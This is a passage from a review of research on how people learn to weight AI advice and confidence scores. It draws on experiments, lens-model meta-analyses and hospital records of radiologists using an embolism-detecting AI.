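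A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the user already knows. If an AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool and the user knows half the pool, the user will already know about half of the AI's cues, however many it has. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the AI's benefit more generally as the value of what it adds to the user's knowledge minus the loss from the user's mistakes in using it. They conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person, unless people get better at using it. Neither model describes how people would learn to use AI better, because the user's awareness and trust are constants in both.

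Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's response and then gave a final answer. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both now dated. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

| AI | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

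Without an AI, people were right 61.2% of the time, so both AIs helped a great deal. But people gave the AI's evidence about 29% of its proper weight. A simulated rule that weighted the AI properly followed GPT-4o on 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants. This raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants, probably because the participants could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning.

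That ability also suggests that 0.29 overstates people's distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts. The participants saw only one response and not this figure, so they could not have weighted the evidence properly even if they had trusted the AI completely. The fact-checkers saw a calibrated number and gave it about the right weight.

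The data provide only a weak test of correlation neglect, because there was little overlap. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. By subject, it was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. They could reject the hypothesis that people ignored the overlap completely, but could not determine how much of it people noticed. They also estimated a single trust factor from all the answers, which measures how people used the AI's advice and not how they learned to use it.

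Overlap between a user's evidence and the AI's may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Amin and colleagues object that Agarwal and colleagues' method assumes a user's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, an assumption that usually fails when the user and the AI share evidence. The fact-checkers' evidence overlapped with the AI's, yet the method's predictions were accurate. A task in which people and the AI rely on nearly the same information would be a harder test.

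### When the AI is better in some cases than in others

Even a user who knows the average overlap and accuracy will make avoidable mistakes if the AI's reliability varies from case to case. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, British general practitioners estimated patients' cancer risk before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. On average, they weighted the algorithm's estimate and their own equally, and the algorithm's influence didn't fall substantially when the two conflicted.

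Equal weights would be right if the doctors and the algorithm were equally accurate and made independent errors. They would be wrong if the doctor knew something important about a patient that the algorithm didn't, or if the algorithm had rarely been tested on that type of patient.

People can also give advice moderate weight without changing many decisions. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed 157 general practitioners 20 descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of colorectal cancer. After seeing an algorithm's risk score, the doctors changed their inclination to refer the patient 26% of the time but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. Both studies compared answers before and after advice, so they measured how people used the advice rather than how they learned.

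Users who do learn where an AI fails face another problem when the AI changes. Amin and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues, who showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but its team with a person less accurate. The inspector who followed the AI on routine bearings and trusted their own judgment on unusual ones was right 92% of the time. Suppose an update makes the AI right 90% of the time on both types, up from an average of 88%. An inspector who keeps the old rule will be right only 88% of the time, because the AI has become worse on routine bearings and the inspector still overrules it on unusual ones. The inspector is still right 80% of the time on unusual bearings, so those results alone wouldn't show that the rule is out of date, and the inspector would have to compare their own record with the AI's to find out.

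### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who never learn the outcomes can still judge an AI by how often it agrees with their own answers, as participants did with advisors in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment.

People can learn something about an AI's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. An inspector who is right 80% of the time will agree with an independent AI on 68% of yes-or-no cases if the AI is also right 80% of the time, and on 56% if it is right 60% of the time. Because the 20-point difference in accuracy produces only a 12-point difference in agreement, the inspector would need about 123 cases to tell these two AIs apart by agreement, compared with 36 by outcomes.

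The inspector can do better by counting only the cases they feel sure about. If they are right on 95% of those, about 47 are enough. But those cases are probably the easy ones, and the AI's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the bearings the inspector needs help with.

When an AI and a person share evidence, their agreement is a misleading guide to the AI's accuracy as well as a slow one. In Kong and colleagues' model, an AI that is right 80% of the time and shares 80% of its evidence with an equally accurate inspector will agree with the inspector on about 86% of cases. A perfect AI would agree on only 80%, since it would disagree whenever the inspector was wrong. An inspector who judged the two AIs by agreement would therefore prefer the less accurate one, which mostly repeats what the inspector already knows.

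People may also differ in whether they look for an AI whose information is independent of their own. According to Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues, some earlier studies found that people recognize the value of independent information, while others found that people favor information that correlates with their own. Users who favor correlated information would disagree with the AI less often, so they would have fewer chances to find out that they or the AI had been wrong.

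## Evidence from professional judgment and deployed AI

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the cases, decided how often the AI would be wrong and controlled when people saw the outcomes. Under Brunswik's principle of representative design, a study's conditions should be a sample of the conditions to which its results are meant to apply. Psychologists don't assume that results from 100 students will hold for radiologists, and Brunswik applied the same reasoning to tasks.

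A researcher can make a study representative by sampling real cases or by inventing cases that resemble them. In *Studies Reviewed in Part II*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage examined 143 studies of judgment. They asked whether each study used real cases and how those cases were sampled. For invented cases, they asked how the researchers analyzed the real task and combined cues to resemble it. A representative study of AI confidence could draw past questions at random from a company's records, together with the AI's answers and scores. Or it could invent questions but copy the real AI's error rate, its reliability curve and the overlap between its evidence and the user's.

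The 50-trial experiment with colored dots shows that people can quickly learn what an almost perfectly informative score means, but it doesn't show how long they would need with an ordinary score. Cue-learning experiments with uncorrelated cues have a similar limitation. They make each cue's weight easy to estimate, but an AI and its user often share evidence, which changes the best weights.

### Averages over 50 years of lens model studies

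Karelaia and Hogarth combined lens model results from 249 task environments in 86 papers. In a Brunswik Society newsletter, they reported totals of 5,079 participants and about 303,000 judgments. The averages in the table come from a 2007 draft, which covered 259 environments from 78 papers.

| Type of study | Achievement | Matching (G) | Consistency (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
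| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Laboratory | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Field | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| With a chance to learn | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Without a chance to learn | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Matching (G) is much lower with more than three cues, while consistency hardly changes. An average G of 0.71 is poor, because a high G is easy to get. The inspector in the workshop example also had a G of 0.71 after giving equal weight to useful evidence and a worthless AI score. People who use AI displays at work may match poorly too, because a confidence score there usually appears beside many other facts.

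The number of cues also explains why matching was lower in field studies. All 48 field studies had more than three cues, compared with 24% of the laboratory studies. Among studies with more than three cues, matching did not differ significantly between field and laboratory, and people in the field were more consistent (0.84 against 0.78). Karelaia and Hogarth also found some overlap between the cues in every field study they could classify, but none in 62% of the laboratory studies.

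Some conclusions changed between the draft and the revised version. The draft reported that people learned little when cues were uncorrelated, but the revised version reported that they responded more to feedback when cues overlapped less. The draft found that people were more consistent in more predictable tasks only in field studies, whereas the revised version found this only in laboratory studies. Robust effects should not change like this between two analyses of largely the same literature, so neither finding is a safe guide to how people will learn about AI.

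In both versions, task information helped people learn and outcome feedback did little. In the draft, achievement rose by 0.29 over the session in studies that gave task information and by 0.15 in studies that gave outcomes. The task-information studies had more room to improve, since achievement started at 0.23 in them and at 0.44 in the outcome studies. After adjusting for starting level, task information still raised the product of matching and consistency by about 0.1, but it had no reliable effect on the gain in achievement. In the revised version, outcome feedback alone made people less consistent and did not improve matching or achievement.

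This seems to contradict the dots experiment, whose participants learned a great deal from outcomes alone, but the difference is probably in the task. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier work in which outcomes helped people in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. Someone who has only a score and soon sees a clear outcome has a simple task, while a doctor with a score, a scan and a long patient history has a complex and uncertain one.

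### Correcting for unreliable measurements

Most published averages understate how well professionals judge, according to Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. Earlier meta-analyses had corrected for small samples but not for measurement error, which lowers correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judgments × reliability of the criterion)

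If a doctor's judgments have a true correlation of 0.50 with the severity of a disease, and both the judgments and the measure of severity have a reliability of 0.73, the observed correlation will be only about 0.37. Kaufmann and colleagues used that reliability for medical judgments when a study did not report its own. Across 49 judgment tasks, their corrections raised average achievement from 0.39 to 0.45, matching from 0.63 to 0.77, and consistency from 0.77 to 0.85.

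The corrected figures are a better guide to how much professionals know, but uncorrected achievement may be closer to what matters for patients, at least when the criterion is measured well. A doctor who would read the same scan differently next week makes more mistakes as a result, and correcting for unreliable judgments removes some of those mistakes from the total.

The estimates also have weaknesses. For fields without reliability data, Kaufmann and colleagues assumed that judgments had a reliability of 0.90, although the average across professions was 0.78. Their corrections for those fields may therefore be too small, leaving the estimates too low. Allowing for unpublished studies lowered some estimates. The estimate for experts in miscellaneous professions, based on only 15 judges, fell from 0.68 to 0.31.

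Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies that gave people continuing feedback or let them learn during the task, because they wanted to describe everyday professional work. Business managers hear little about how accurate their judgments were, and physicians lose track of patients who don't return or who go to another doctor. The uncorrected achievement of 0.39 is close to the 0.44 in Karelaia and Hogarth's studies without a chance to learn, and far below the 0.60 in their studies with one. The learning studies used more predictable tasks, but their achievement was still higher after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for this. Experiments with feedback on every trial therefore probably overstate achievement at work.

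### Radiologists and AI

A 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave radiologists an AI's predictions as precise probabilities, such as the chance of pneumonia. As *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarizes the results, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and neglected the overlap between its predictions and their own information.

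These errors have partly opposite effects, so simply persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. In Kong and colleagues' model, some distrust partly protected users who ignored the overlap.

The fact-checkers in the later experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky gave the AI about the right weight. But they knew that its score was calibrated, they saw the right answer after every statement, and they didn't have years of professional experience to weigh against the score. Any of these differences could matter, and comparing the two experiments can't separate their effects. The averages from the radiology experiment, like the studies of British doctors and cancer algorithms, show how doctors used the predictions but not how that use would change with experience.

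Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow the staggered introduction of an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The records covered more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the AI was. They may instead have become used to agreeing with it, or the software, the patients or the mix of radiologists may have changed. Even if the same radiologists were reading the same kinds of scan, the rejection rate would not show whether they had become better at recognizing the AI's errors. The next table illustrates this with 100 positive findings, of which 85 are assumed to be right. The total number of rejections in each row comes from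 the study, and the rest is invented.

| Situation | Right findings rejected | Wrong findings rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 | 12 | 79 |
| Year two: radiologists recognize the AI's errors | 0 | 12 | 97 |
| Year two: radiologists accept more of everything | 7 | 5 | 83 |
| Year two: radiologists stop catching errors | 12 | 0 | 73 |

In the third row, the radiologists catch fewer of the AI's errors than before, and their accuracy improves only because most of the AI findings they used to reject were right. A hospital that saw both agreement and accuracy rise might wrongly conclude that its staff had learned when to doubt the AI.

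Follow-up scans provide some evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right, but it is hard to interpret. When radiologists had diagnosed an embolism against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no embolism. Either the first diagnosis was wrong or the clot had cleared by then. Patients who get a second scan may also differ from those who don't.

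Individual radiologists varied widely around these averages. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Agreement was highest among radiologists who engaged moderately with the AI, and lower among those who engaged with it a little or a lot. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that people simply trust the AI more as they use it more.

These records cover decisions about positive and negative findings, so they mainly provide evidence about baseline trust. To study confidence sensitivity, a hospital would need to record the AI's score, the radiologist's opinion before seeing it, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis. A researcher could then estimate baseline trust and confidence sensitivity separately for each month. Baseline trust would rise if radiologists were only becoming more willing to agree, while confidence sensitivity would move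 toward its best value if they were learning what the scores meant.

### How work differs from the laboratory

People at work usually have more time to learn than people in an experiment, which should help. The radiologists in the hospital study read an average of about 250 scans each, five times the number of trials in the dots experiment. But the relevant cases can still be few. If the AI had reported an embolism on one scan in ten, each radiologist would have seen about 25 positive findings, fewer than the 40 or so answers needed to learn that "90%" means 75%. Karelaia and Hogarth's draft contains some evidence that people improve more with more trials, although the effect did not appear in all their analyses.

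People learn more slowly, or not at all, when they don't see outcomes. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) say in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* that decision-makers outside the laboratory rarely get feedback on their accuracy. In the AI experiments, participants who saw no outcomes mostly took scores at face value. Delay should also slow learning, because a radiologist who sees a follow-up scan a month later may not remember the AI's original score. The evidence on delay is weaker, since the AI experiments described earlier either showed outcomes promptly or withheld them.

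Outcomes can also be missing for some kinds of cases and not others. Suppose an employer uses an AI that gives each job applicant a 60% or 90% chance of doing well, and hires only those with 90%. The employer will eventually find out whether 90% is too high, but can't find out whether the applicants with 60% would have done just as well. More hiring won't help unless the employer occasionally hires someone with a 60% score.

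An accurate AI makes few errors, and this slows learning about its confidence too. Participants in the dots experiment saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a user needs 500 answers to see as many, and more than a third of users will see none in their first 20. The sample-size formula used earlier shows how hard small differences are to detect at high accuracy:

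| Displayed score | True accuracy | Answers needed at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 40 |
| 99% | 95% | About 90 |
| 99% | 98% | About 980 |

In the last row, the AI makes twice as many errors as its score implies. That could matter a great deal in medicine, yet a doctor might use the AI for years without noticing.

High stakes may speed learning by making people pay attention. In Adelman's experiments with misleading cue names, task information helped only when participants were highly motivated. Larger winnings may also explain why people used a reliable score better in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues than in the dots experiment, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

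Stakes can also hide what people have learned. If missing an embolism is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat whenever the chance of an embolism is above 10%. That doctor will treat at both 20% and 90%, however well they understand the difference. Researchers who looked only at treatment decisions would wrongly conclude that the doctor ignored the score.

Professional expertise doesn't seem to make people better at weighting cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's revised analysis, experts matched the best weights no better than novices, though they may have applied their own weights more consistently. After Kaufmann and colleagues' corrections, average achievement was 0.47 for experts and 0.46 for students. Only one of their studies compared experts and students on the same tasks, so the similar averages may partly reflect differences in the tasks each group did.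 Experts also tend to discount advice more than novices do, which could slow their learning about a good AI.

Expertise should help people check an AI's answers. A radiologist can look at the scan again and may recognize a mistake without waiting for the outcome. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) measured how accurate physicians were with different AI displays and with no AI. Physicians who weren't radiologists depended more on the AI and were more vulnerable to its errors. But when the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy was about as low without its advice as with it, which suggests that the AI made its errors on cases that were hard for people too. Checking by eye may therefore fail most often on the cases the AI gets wrong, which would lead a user who relied on such checks to overestimate the AI's accuracy.

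Being able to check answers speeds learning only if people check the ones that seem likely to be right. In the photograph experiment by Sah and colleagues, people paid for feedback less often when an advisor was confident.

Time pressure probably slows learning. It made Tsao's students weight cues more equally, but this is thin evidence from a single dissertation that used abstract cues. Busy people may also be tempted, as the fact-checkers were, to skip work when an AI is confident. If they do, they have less evidence of their own for noticing a confident error.

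People at work switch from one AI to another, and "90%" may not mean the same thing on both. Suppose a user has seen 100 answers marked 90% from an old model, of which 75 were right. The new model is calibrated, and 36 of its first 40 answers marked 90% are right. A user who pools both sets of answers will estimate the new model's accuracy on such answers as (75 + 36) / 140, or 79%. A newcomer who sees only the new model's 40 answers, and starts with a belief of 90% held as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, will stay at 90%.

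Experience would have helped if the new model had been like the old one. With 30 right answers out of 40, the experienced user's estimate would be 75%, which is correct, while the newcomer's would still be 78%. The results on carry-over suggest that people will pool their experience of different models too much. Brehmer's students treated two cues too much alike, and mistrust in the betting experiment spread from one topic to another. An employer could reduce the problem by telling staff when the model changes and how accurate the new one has been at each confidence score.
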